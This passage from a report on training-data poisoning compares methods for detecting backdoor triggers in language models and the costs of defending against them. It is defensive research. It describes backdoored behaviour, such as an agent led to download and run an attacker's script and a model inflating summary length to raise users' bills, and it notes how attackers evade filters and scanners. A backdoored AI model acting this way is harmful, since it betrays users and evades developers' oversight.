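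BAIT works only if the target is a fixed string, so Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't use it on the insecure-code models. BAIT should suit Hu and colleagues' command-line attack, whose output includes a fixed web address. But a command to download a file begins like many harmless commands, so the first word alone might not lead the model to produce the attacker's version.

In Microsoft's tests, BAIT also often selected the wrong string because it scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to identify suspicious strings. Any common text that a model completes with high probability, such as a proverb or a software licence, could cause this problem.

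ICLScan, the other competitor, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the model's prompt and measures how readily the model imitates them. Poisoned models are supposed to imitate them more readily. The method is quick, but in Microsoft's tests it detected nothing unless the examples contained the exact target sentence, and a developer who already knew that sentence could search the corpus for it instead.

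### Building a trigger one token at a time

A stepwise search starts with single tokens and extends the most promising ones. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method against a backdoor that makes a model write summaries several times longer than the user requested. Users who pay per token would pay more, and might not suspect anything because the summaries are accurate.

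The search first scores every English token in the vocabulary by how much it lengthens the model's answers, then keeps the best ten. Next it tries every possible second token before and after each of those ten, and again keeps the best ten. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 10%.

Looking only for long answers mostly turns up words such as "expanded" and "detailed", which lengthen the answers of clean models too. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when a candidate shifts the model's activations in the same direction as an open request for a long summary:

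score = extra length − λ × similarity to an open request

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the penalty raised the rank of "seriously" among single tokens from 150th to seventh.

With the penalty, the search flagged at least eight of every ten poisoned models in each test, but also 13 of 80 clean ones. Without it, the search flagged 66 of the 80 clean models. The penalty also helped the search recover the three-token trigger. Across ten models in each test, the search found 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens with the penalty and 7 to 19 without it. *CSO-LLM* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reports a similar pattern for models that sort text into categories. Competing methods could sometimes recover a one-token trigger, but the gap between them and the paper's method was much larger for a three-token phrase.

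Li, Yang and colleagues measure cost in vocabulary scans. If T is the time for one scan of every single token, N is the number of candidates kept and J is the length of the trigger, the search takes about:

T + N × T × (2 + 3 + … + J)

With ten candidates and a three-token trigger, the search takes 51 scans. Choosing the method's settings requires running the same search on ten copies of the model that were deliberately kept clean or poisoned, which brings the total to 261 scans. One scan of an 8-billion-parameter model took 12 to 17 minutes on an A100, so all 261 would take 52 to 74 hours.

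If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same job on the reference model would take 457 to 647 GPU-hours. That would cost $1,400 to $2,000 at the H100 price, without accounting for the H100's higher speed. The scans covered only about 41,000 English tokens. Covering all 128,000 tokens would cost $4,400 to $6,300, still far less than testing every pair by brute force.

The number of scans also rises slowly with the length of the trigger. A nine-token trigger would take 441 scans before calibration, while brute force would be infeasible. But a stepwise search works only if part of the trigger has a measurable effect on its own. If the model responds only to the whole phrase, the first scan gives no useful ranking and the program extends the wrong tokens.

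The developer also needs to know which behaviour to measure. Here the researchers measured summary length, using 150 clean examples each of short and long summaries to define what was normal. Looking for insecure code or a malicious command would require a different score, and checking code takes longer than counting tokens.

An imperfectly recovered trigger can still help repair a model. Li, Yang and colleagues tested models whose real triggers made answers 1.6 to 7.3 times as long. After they trained each model to ignore its recovered trigger, the real trigger lengthened answers by at most 13.5%.

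### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these searches run the suspect model thousands of times, but Khilar shows that a trigger can sometimes be read from the weights alone. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a fine-tuned copy to isolate what fine-tuning changed. For each token, it calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers affect that token.

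Those raw numbers are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a group of clean fine-tuned models:

z = (token's score − its average in clean models) / its standard deviation in clean models

The method takes the token with the highest z, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, as its guess. That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar also compared the standardized and raw scores directly on three models. The standardized score found the trigger in all three, and the raw score found it in none.

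The calculation needs only about five clean fine-tuned models and one set of measurements on the trusted base model, which took less than 15 minutes on one GPU. But the models in the main count had only about 360 million parameters, and larger ones could be much harder. Another weight-based detector that Khilar cites was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but little better than chance at 7 billion. The TrojAI programme also concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

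The method compares a suspect model with the trusted model it came from, so it can't be used on a model poisoned in pretraining, which has no trusted earlier version. Another model trained from scratch can't serve as the reference, because models that start from different random parameters have no matching weights to subtract.

If the poison entered only in the last 10% of training, the developer could use the checkpoint from just before that stage. The method would also need about five clean repeats of the stage, at $2.2 million each. Any of these clean models could replace the suspect one, so the developer would have no reason to scan it.

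### Classifiers on internal activations

A developer can use a small classifier on a model's activations to check for signs that a trigger has already set off a backdoor. In a 70-billion-parameter model like Llama 3 70B, each token has an activation of 8,192 numbers at each layer, and a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. That takes about 16,000 operations, compared with 140 billion to run the model on the same token, so the developer could check every customer prompt with almost no extra computation.

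Training the classifier is harder than running it. In earlier work at Anthropic, simple classifiers accurately predicted when a backdoored model would misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that responded to a trigger but not to ordinary text or translation requests. They scored each feature by F1, which reaches 100% only if the feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else.

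The best features in the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 100% when about 1% of the autoencoders' training examples contained triggers. With no triggers in the training examples, the best features still scored 82% for one trigger and 91% for another. In a later layer, the best score for the first trigger was 17%.

Antoun and colleagues describe the trigger-free test as an approximation of a blind audit, but they used triggered prompts to identify the best features. A real auditor would have thousands of features and no way to tell which ones mattered. The researchers conclude that tracing how a trigger causes the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

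Each autoencoder in the main tests was trained on 4 billion tokens. Running the reference model over that much text would cost about $1,900, and training the autoencoders would add to that. It is doubtful that the method would work at 70 billion parameters, since the researchers couldn't train reliable autoencoders for a model with 24 billion.

Finding a feature that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily let a developer disable the trigger. Many near-perfect detectors had almost no effect on the model's behaviour when switched off. A developer could still use such a feature to block suspicious prompts.

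### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Except for the autoencoder study, all these experiments used backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

| Method | What the developer must know or have | Largest model tested | Stage of poisoning | Estimated cost at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The kind of bad behaviour, for the final test | 14 billion | Fine-tuning | $4–980 |
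| BAIT | A fixed target sentence | 8 billion, in Microsoft's tests | Fine-tuning | About $310 |
| Stepwise search | The bad behaviour and some clean examples | 12 billion | Fine-tuning | $1,400–6,300 |
| Weight reading | A trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | 0.5 billion | Fine-tuning | Not usable on a model poisoned throughout pretraining |
| Sparse autoencoders | The trigger, to choose features | 8 billion | Pretraining | $1,900 plus autoencoder training |

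The difference between poisoning fine-tuning data and poisoning a pretraining corpus matters most for Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the model having memorized the poison. In its fixed-output tests, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. In the reference corpus, 250 poisoned documents would be one document in every 60 million, and the model would go through post-training afterwards. The scanner also starts with a prompt that imitates the chat markers that came just before the trigger in fine-tuning. A poisoned web page has no chat markers, so there is no particular reason to expect that prompt to make the model reproduce the page.

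Gaperon, the family of French and English models that Bouger and colleagues also used, is the best available test case. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) gave the models two language-switching triggers, one for French and one for German, each made of three Latin words. They used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger and included each sample once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. This experiment is much closer to a realistic pretraining run than the others, although it used about 100 times as many poisoned samples as Souly and colleagues' attack needed.

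The developers report that both triggers work very reliably.

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

In the later paper *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give the same 98.9% for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model, but they dropped the German one because it gave "inconsistent results". The inconsistency was in their attempt to trace the trigger through the model, and they didn't publish a success rate lower than the earlier 98.3%. They blame the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. Most likely, the German trigger works but is hard to study.

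Apertus, the Swiss model, also has a planted German trigger, but it may not work. Antoun and colleagues mention in a footnote that the released models didn't respond to it reliably in preliminary tests. They think the developers may have used too few poisoned conversations, only 50, each repeated twice. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

Detectors that look for unusual activity might miss Gaperon's triggers, because the triggers appear to use some of the same parts of the model as ordinary French or German text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for each trigger. Between three and six of the top ten were also among the top ten for ordinary text in French or German. By chance, there would usually be no overlap.

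A detector that looks for signs of French could fail too. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to tell French from English at each layer. In many of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labelled triggered text as English, although the model was about to write in French. Disrupting the trigger's signal at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout, but it became recognizable as French only near the end of the network.

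Gaperon's triggers depend more on keeping each word intact than on word order. The French trigger worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were reversed. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, only 12% of prompts favoured French. Kulumba and colleagues also suggest that all three words have to be present. If so, a stepwise search that starts with one token might find no partial effect to guide its next step.

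The obvious next experiment is to run Microsoft's scanner and a stepwise search on Gaperon, which neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Li, Yang and colleagues included in their tests. Running both on the 8-billion-parameter model would cost a few hundred dollars at most.

### What a clean scan means

If a scan finds a trigger, the developer can check it by running the model a few hundred times with and without the trigger, and can then search the corpus for the phrase. There is no similar check when a scan finds nothing, so the model may be clean or the scanner may have missed a backdoor.

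How much a clean result should reassure the developer depends on the scanner's detection rate. For a scanner that never raises false alarms:

chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = (p₀ × m) / (p₀ × m + 1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the chance of a backdoor before the scan and m is the share of backdoors the scanner misses. Suppose p₀ is 10%. With the 12% miss rate from Microsoft's fixed-output tests, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor to 1.3%. If the scanner misses 80% of backdoors planted in pretraining, a clean scan lowers it only to 8.2%. Nobody has measured the miss rate for such backdoors, so the developer can't know which figure is closer to the truth.

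Backdoors are especially easy to miss when their triggers work only occasionally. Every trigger in Microsoft's fixed-output tests worked at least 81% of the time, but some of the pretraining backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied worked far less often. If a trigger works on 1% of attempts, a scanner that tries the exact phrase on 24 questions has a 79% chance of detecting nothing unusual. That success rate might still be enough for an attacker targeting an automated agent that runs thousands of times a day.

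Souly and colleagues point out that researchers must wait until after safety training to test for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Before then, the model continues harmful text anyway, so the backdoor is invisible. A developer therefore can't rely on early scans to decide whether an expensive run is worth finishing.

Running several scanners helps less than their separate detection rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same backdoors. Most are designed to find backdoors with a fixed trigger, and some also require a fixed output. A backdoor that responds to a topic or a style of writing could get past all of them. In experiments, attackers who knew how a scanner worked have also evaded some of them.

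Khilar summarizes cryptographic research proving that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, whereas someone who poisons web pages controls only some of the training text. Khilar also cites an argument that an auditor could, in principle, reconstruct any backdoor that a model can learn from poisoned data. So the proofs don't rule out a reliable scanner for poisoned corpora, but nobody has demonstrated one.

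A developer could measure its scanner's miss rate by planting harmless triggers during pretraining, as Gaperon's developers did. Adding 20 different triggers would cost almost nothing, and the developer could then test whether the scanner finds them in the finished model without being given the triggers. If it found only five, a clean scan would be very weak evidence that a model has no backdoors. Finding all 20 would give the developer more confidence about backdoors of the same kind, but an attacker might have chosen another kind.

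## How far each defence raises the attacker's cost

An attacker's cost is n × c / p, where n is the number of poisoned documents the attack needs, c is the price of each attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt reaches the corpus. A defence can raise this cost by increasing n or c, or by reducing p. But the cheapest attacks cost so little that even a tenfold increase adds less than $20,000, so a developer should also consider what losses a defence would prevent.

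### What each defence changes

Filters and rules about sources both lower p. Graf and colleagues suggest three rules for handling comments. The extraction program could remove comments or filter them separately from the article, the developer could give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or the developer could compare each page with an earlier crawl and treat new visitor text as riskier. Going by their tests, rewriting the corpus with a language model would lower p by a factor of about 80 for gibberish but only 1.5 for claims that one company is better than another.

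Account and identity requirements raise c, but website owners, not AI developers, impose them. Of the pages Graf and colleagues found that accept comments without an account, 79% used WordPress, so a change to WordPress could close most of the open forms.

Clean training may raise n, but Souly and colleagues didn't measure how many more documents an attacker would then need.

Detection makes the attacker try again. If it stops a fraction d of attacks, and every new attack has the same chance of getting through, the expected cost per success is:

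n × c / (p × (1 − d))

Provenance records and search indexes help a developer act on what a filter or scan has found, but they do not by themselves change any of these terms.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents, each attempt costs one cent, and p is 0.13%, as in the simulated comment attack:

250 × $0.01 / 0.0013 = $1,923

| Change | Attacker's bill | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
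| None | $1,923 | – |
| p halved | $3,846 | $1,923 |
| p cut tenfold | $19,231 | $17,308 |
| Detection stops 88% of attacks | $16,026 | $14,103 |

Halving p adds $1,923 whether the developer spent $500 or $5 million on the filter.

The assumed price of one cent per page tried may be too high. Only 3.4% of pages have comments, so it works out to 29 cents per comment posted. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a 2022 study found that about ten euros buys 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, or roughly five cents each. At that price the whole attack would cost about $330, though posting on thousands of separate websites might be harder than on one platform.

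Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output (88%), but that rate may not carry over to pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors from fine-tuning, and a model might not memorize 250 poisoned documents among 15 billion well enough for the scanner to recover them.

Even for fine-tuned models, 41 is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the scanner's detection rate runs from about 74% to 95%, which puts the attacker's expected cost between $7,500 and $36,000. If the scanner caught only 20% of pretraining backdoors, it would add $480 to the attacker's cost.

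The formula also assumes that an attacker who gets caught has to pay again. If the developer repairs the model but leaves the poisoned pages in the crawl, the attacker gets another attempt on the next model without paying again.

Attackers may also adapt. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) points out that if an attacker knows exactly how strict a filter is, the obvious move is to place the poison just inside its limit. The paper therefore treats poisoning as a game in which the defender may do better by varying the filter unpredictably. Adapting can be difficult in practice, as Graf and colleagues found when they tried rewording comments to get past the filters.

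An attacker could also try to lower n. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that choosing a more effective set of poisoned fine-tuning examples took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, which would cost $210 to $270 on rented H100s. If the same effort worked for pretraining, the attacker would break even if it reduced n by about 14%.

### Why account checks add less than their price

Requiring a phone number for every account adds a cost to each fake identity that varies by country. The University of Cambridge tracks what vendors charge to pass these checks. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

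The comment attack involves posting about 6,500 comments. If each one needed its own account, verification would add about $1,700 at the US price and $32,000 at the Japanese price. If each account could post 100 comments, it would add only $17 or $320. Attackers can also register accounts in countries where verification is cheaper, since those accounts often work elsewhere.

The list price can also understate what an attacker pays. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. Without refunds, a working account from the first provider would cost nearly five times the advertised price.

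Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse what happens when one phone number can verify several accounts. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has other costs of a, then pricing every account as if it needed its own number overstates the attacker's cost by up to:

(K + a) / (K / m + a)

These estimates use prices from a study of fake Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. If a SIM card costs 14 cents and each account has other costs of 0.57 cents, limiting each card to one account instead of five raises the attacker's cost per account by a factor of 4.3. If a SIM card costs 42 cents, the factor is only 1.6, because the attacker's cheapest option under the limit is a 14-cent code that verifies one account.

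Raising the price of a check can charge honest users more without affecting the attacker, as in the 42-cent case, where an honest user buys a single code but the attacker buys SIM cards. Limiting each phone number to three accounts works better. It raises the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74, and an honest user with one account pays nothing extra. However, it inconveniences people who have good reasons to keep several accounts.

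Identity checks raise the attacker's cost more for voting than for commenting. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) estimates the cost of manipulating crowdsourced fact-checks at $3 a month per account and about five cents per rating. Each rating needs a separate account, so the attacker pays the account price every time. A $3 account that posts 300 comments in a month adds only one cent to the cost of each comment.

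Checking commenters' IDs would raise the attacker's cost much more. *SoK: The Ghost Trilemma* (2023) lists fake IDs at $200 each, so an attack that needed one ID per comment would cost an extra $1.3 million. However, few websites would require a passport to post a comment.

### What the defender spends and what the attacker pays

No published work seems to compare poisoning defences in dollars. The closest research deals with related problems or measures cost differently. *Let Them Steal* (2026) calculates an attacker-to-defender cost ratio for a trap against people who copy a model by querying it. The defender builds the trap once, while the number of queries it wastes grows with the attacker's budget. A poisoning filter has a similar advantage, because the developer pays for it once and it raises costs for everyone who attacks that corpus.

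*TARE* (2026) measures how much backdoor repairs lower a model's benchmark scores. Two repairs to a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by 11.5 points on average. An otherwise identical model that had never been poisoned scored only 1.4 points higher after the same repairs. Most of the loss therefore came from the repairs themselves, and a developer who repaired a clean model by mistake would also incur it. The dollar figures in the next table exclude such losses.

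The table uses the $1,923 attack and the higher estimate where a defence has a range of costs. It excludes wages.

| Defence | Defender's cost | Effect on the attack | Added attacker cost | Attacker dollars per defender dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | $980 (assumed running time) | Stops 88% (measured, but on fine-tuned models) | $14,100 | 14 |
| Same scanner, weaker result | $980 (assumed running time) | Stops 20% (assumed) | $480 | 0.5 |
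| Removing comments during extraction | $10,000 (assumed to match the cost of filtering) | p falls tenfold (assumed) | $17,300 | 1.7 |
| Provenance records that include usernames | $2,800 (extrapolated from measured slowdowns) | One $0.26 account per comment (measured price, assumed response) | $1,700 | 0.6 |
| Classifier with 1 billion parameters | $103,000 (calculated from compute) | p falls tenfold (assumed) | $17,300 | 0.17 |
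| Same classifier, weaker result | $103,000 (calculated from compute) | p halves (assumed) | $1,900 | 0.02 |
| Continued clean training | $260,000 (measured length of training) | n doubles (assumed) | $1,900 | 0.007 |
| N-gram scan without a known string | $1,700 (assumed speed) | None | $0 | 0 |
| Retraining after removing the poison | $21.7 million (measured GPU-hours) | Attacker has to start again | $1,900 | 0.00009 |

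How much provenance records raise the attacker's cost depends on how the attacker responds. If a developer can find and delete everything posted from one account, an attacker who uses that account for 100 comments could lose them all at once. The attacker can avoid this by using a separate account for each comment, but must then pay for every account. Provenance records could therefore work like a limit on how many comments share an account, as long as websites require verified accounts and the crawler saves usernames.

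Ranking defences by this ratio favours cheap ones, even if they achieve little. A $4 scan that added $40 to the attacker's costs would have a ratio of 10, far better than the classifier's, but no attacker would notice the extra $40. A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily afford even $20,000, so none of the defences in the table would deter one by cost alone.

### Judging a defence by the losses it prevents

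A developer doesn't need to bankrupt the attacker. It needs the defence to save more than it costs. If screening the corpus costs S and a forced retrain costs C, screening is worth buying when it lowers the probability of that retrain by more than S / C. For a $100,000 screen and a $20 million retrain:

$100,000 / $20,000,000 = 0.5%

Lowering the chance from 2% to 1.4% would avoid $120,000 in expected costs, so it would be worthwhile. To be worth its cost, a $10,000 program that removes comments has to lower the chance by only 0.05 percentage points. Having a commercial language model read the whole corpus, which costs $9.75 million, would have to lower it by 49 points.

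The only difficult input to the rule is the chance of a forced retrain without screening. If that chance is 0.3%, a $100,000 screen isn't worth the money on these grounds, even if it prevents every forced retrain. If it prevents half of them, the chance has to be at least 1% for the screen to break even.

C can also be much smaller. Continued pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took 1.5 million GPU-hours, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). At $3.10 an hour, repeating only that stage would cost $4.7 million. To break even, a $100,000 screen of its data would have to lower the probability of repeating the stage by 2.2 percentage points. However, a stage with fewer documents should cost less to screen.

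Security economists use a more general version of this reasoning. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) summarizes the original 2002 model, in which a company chooses the spending that maximizes the expected loss it avoids minus the money it spends. For the two types of relationship between spending and risk that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

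With a 1% chance of a $20 million retrain, the expected loss is $200,000, so the model's limit on optimal spending is about $74,000. A $100,000 screen that cut the chance to 0.4% would be better than doing nothing. But if the model's assumptions hold, the developer could do better by spending less, perhaps by screening only the riskiest part of the corpus.

Harm to users could be larger than C. In the attack Hu and colleagues tested, the poisoned agent downloads a script from a fixed address, and the attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the model. A language model classified 98.5% of the commands produced by the more effective trigger as ones that would have downloaded and run the script.

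Suppose people use such an agent 100 million times before anyone discovers the backdoor, and the trigger appears in one session in 10,000. At a single-try success rate of 50.9%, the attacker would take over about 5,100 machines. If each cost $5,000 to clean up, the damage would be about $25 million. Only the success rate was measured. The other inputs are assumptions, but they aren't extreme for a popular coding tool. Adding $25 million of harm to a $20 million retrain lowers the break-even point for the $100,000 screen to 0.22 percentage points.

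This way of judging also favours defences that limit the damage from a successful backdoor without raising the attacker's cost. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for instance by isolating the agent or asking a person to approve risky actions.

Microsoft's scanner has the best ratio in the table, but a developer has already paid for training by the time it scans the model, and may have to pay again if the scan finds a backdoor. The scan saves money if it protects users from harm, or if it recovers a trigger that the developer can unlearn for less than $100 instead of retraining.

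### Shared pages and shared defences

One poisoned page can reach many developers. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open training datasets, according to Graf and colleagues. If ten developers' filters all let through the same 250 documents, the $1,923 attack costs $192 per developer. Filters differ, so the real saving would be smaller. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar advantage after training. People reuse models because they are expensive to train, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach all its users.

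Developers can also share costs. If ten of them each ran a classifier over much the same web pages, they would spend about $1 million in total. If they split the cost of one run and shared the results, each would pay about $10,000. A shared scan of a popular open model would cost its users almost nothing.

Indexing all of Common Crawl would cost $384,000, plus $35,000 a month for storage. Ten developers splitting the indexing cost would pay $38,400 each, more than the $14,500 to $25,000 a developer would pay to index its own corpus. With 20 developers, each share would fall to $19,200, and each developer could also search the pages its filters removed. Xu and colleagues already offer free public search of the 45.6 TB of text they indexed. They also publish a bulletin that tracks leaked benchmark questions in new crawls, and someone could run a similar one for poisoned passages. Scanning a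 corpus for every listed passage would then cost a developer at most $1,700.

Attackers could read a public list to learn which passages to abandon, or search the public index to see whether the crawler had saved their pages. And if one developer wrongly listed a legitimate website, ten models could lose its text. Sharing the list only among developers would hide it from most attackers but would leave out smaller projects.

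### Using the defences together

The defences work best when each one supplies what the next one needs. Suppose a developer suspects that its finished model has a backdoor:

1. **Scan the model.** The scanner recovers a suspicious string, such as "marmalade lighthouse", for $4 to $980.
2. **Test the string.** The developer confirms that it changes the model's behaviour.
3. **Search the corpus.** An index finds the documents that contain the string within seconds. Without an index, a one-pass scan takes 13 to 130 hours on the reference server.
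4. **Trace the source.** Provenance records identify the sites or accounts behind those documents and list everything else they supplied. With a system like Xue's, this might take about an hour and a half.
5. **Repair the model.** The developer can unlearn the trigger, or retrain without the documents it has found.

Excluding the repair, this costs less than $3,000 if the developer already has provenance records and uses a one-pass scan.

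Going from the scan to the search is the step most likely to fail. The scan can succeed by finding any string that sets off the backdoor, but an exact search works only if that string appears in the poisoned text. In Microsoft's fixed-output tests, the recovered and real triggers matched perfectly in two families of models, but their average similarity was only 0.65 in the Llama 3.1 models. In one insecure-code model, the recovered string set off the backdoor but was unrelated to the real trigger, so searching the corpus for it would probably find nothing useful.

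The procedure's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. This estimate assumes that 80% of the recovered strings are good enough to search for and that the records lead to the source 90% of the time. If the scanner finds 88% of backdoors, the procedure succeeds in 63% of cases. If the scanner finds only 20% of pretraining backdoors, that falls to 14%.

When defences act independently, their effects on the attacker's cost multiply. A filter that cuts p tenfold and a scanner that stops 88% of attacks would together raise the cost from $1,923 to about $160,000, whereas the increases from using each alone add up to about $31,000. But the two may not be independent, because the same poison may get past both. A fluent document with an ordinary trigger is hard to filter, and a backdoor that responds to a topic instead of a fixed phrase is hard to find by scanning.

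### Which assumptions change the ranking

The ratios change greatly with n, but their order hardly changes. The next table shows the same classifier, assumed to cut p tenfold, against different attacks at one cent per attempt.

| Attack | Bill without the classifier | Added by the classifier | Attacker dollars per defender dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments in the corpus | $1,900 | $17,300 | 0.17 |
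| 8,400 comments, if the amount of text matters | $65,000 | $580,000 | 5.6 |
| 150,000 documents, if a 0.001% share matters | $1.15 million | $10.4 million | 101 |
| 250 timed Wikipedia edits | $38 | $350 | 0.003 |

Whether the classifier costs the attacker more than the developer depends on whether poisoning needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. If it needs a fixed share, filtering could make the attack too expensive for most people. For simple backdoors, the best evidence suggests that it needs a fixed number, in which case the classifier adds far less to the attacker's costs than the developer spends on it.

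The scanner's detection rate can change the ranking of the defences. At its higher estimated cost of $980, the scanner has a better ratio than removing comments only if it finds more than about 47% of backdoors planted in pretraining. At the low estimate of $4, it has a better ratio even if it finds 1%. Measuring the detection rate would do more to settle the ranking than improving the estimate of n.

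The comparison also depends on c, the price of an attempt. If an attacker automates everything and c falls to a tenth of a cent, a tenfold cut in p adds only $1,730 to the attacker's cost. Separate verified accounts still cost about $1,700, so provenance records with usernames then have a better ratio than removing comments. The two ratios are equal when c is about a third of a cent.

An attacker can also switch to another route. Timed Wikipedia edits are 50 times as likely as comments to reach a snapshot, so an attack using edits would cost no more than one using comments even if each edit cost 50 cents. If the developer removed every comment from the corpus, an attacker who could make edits at that price would still pay about $1,923.
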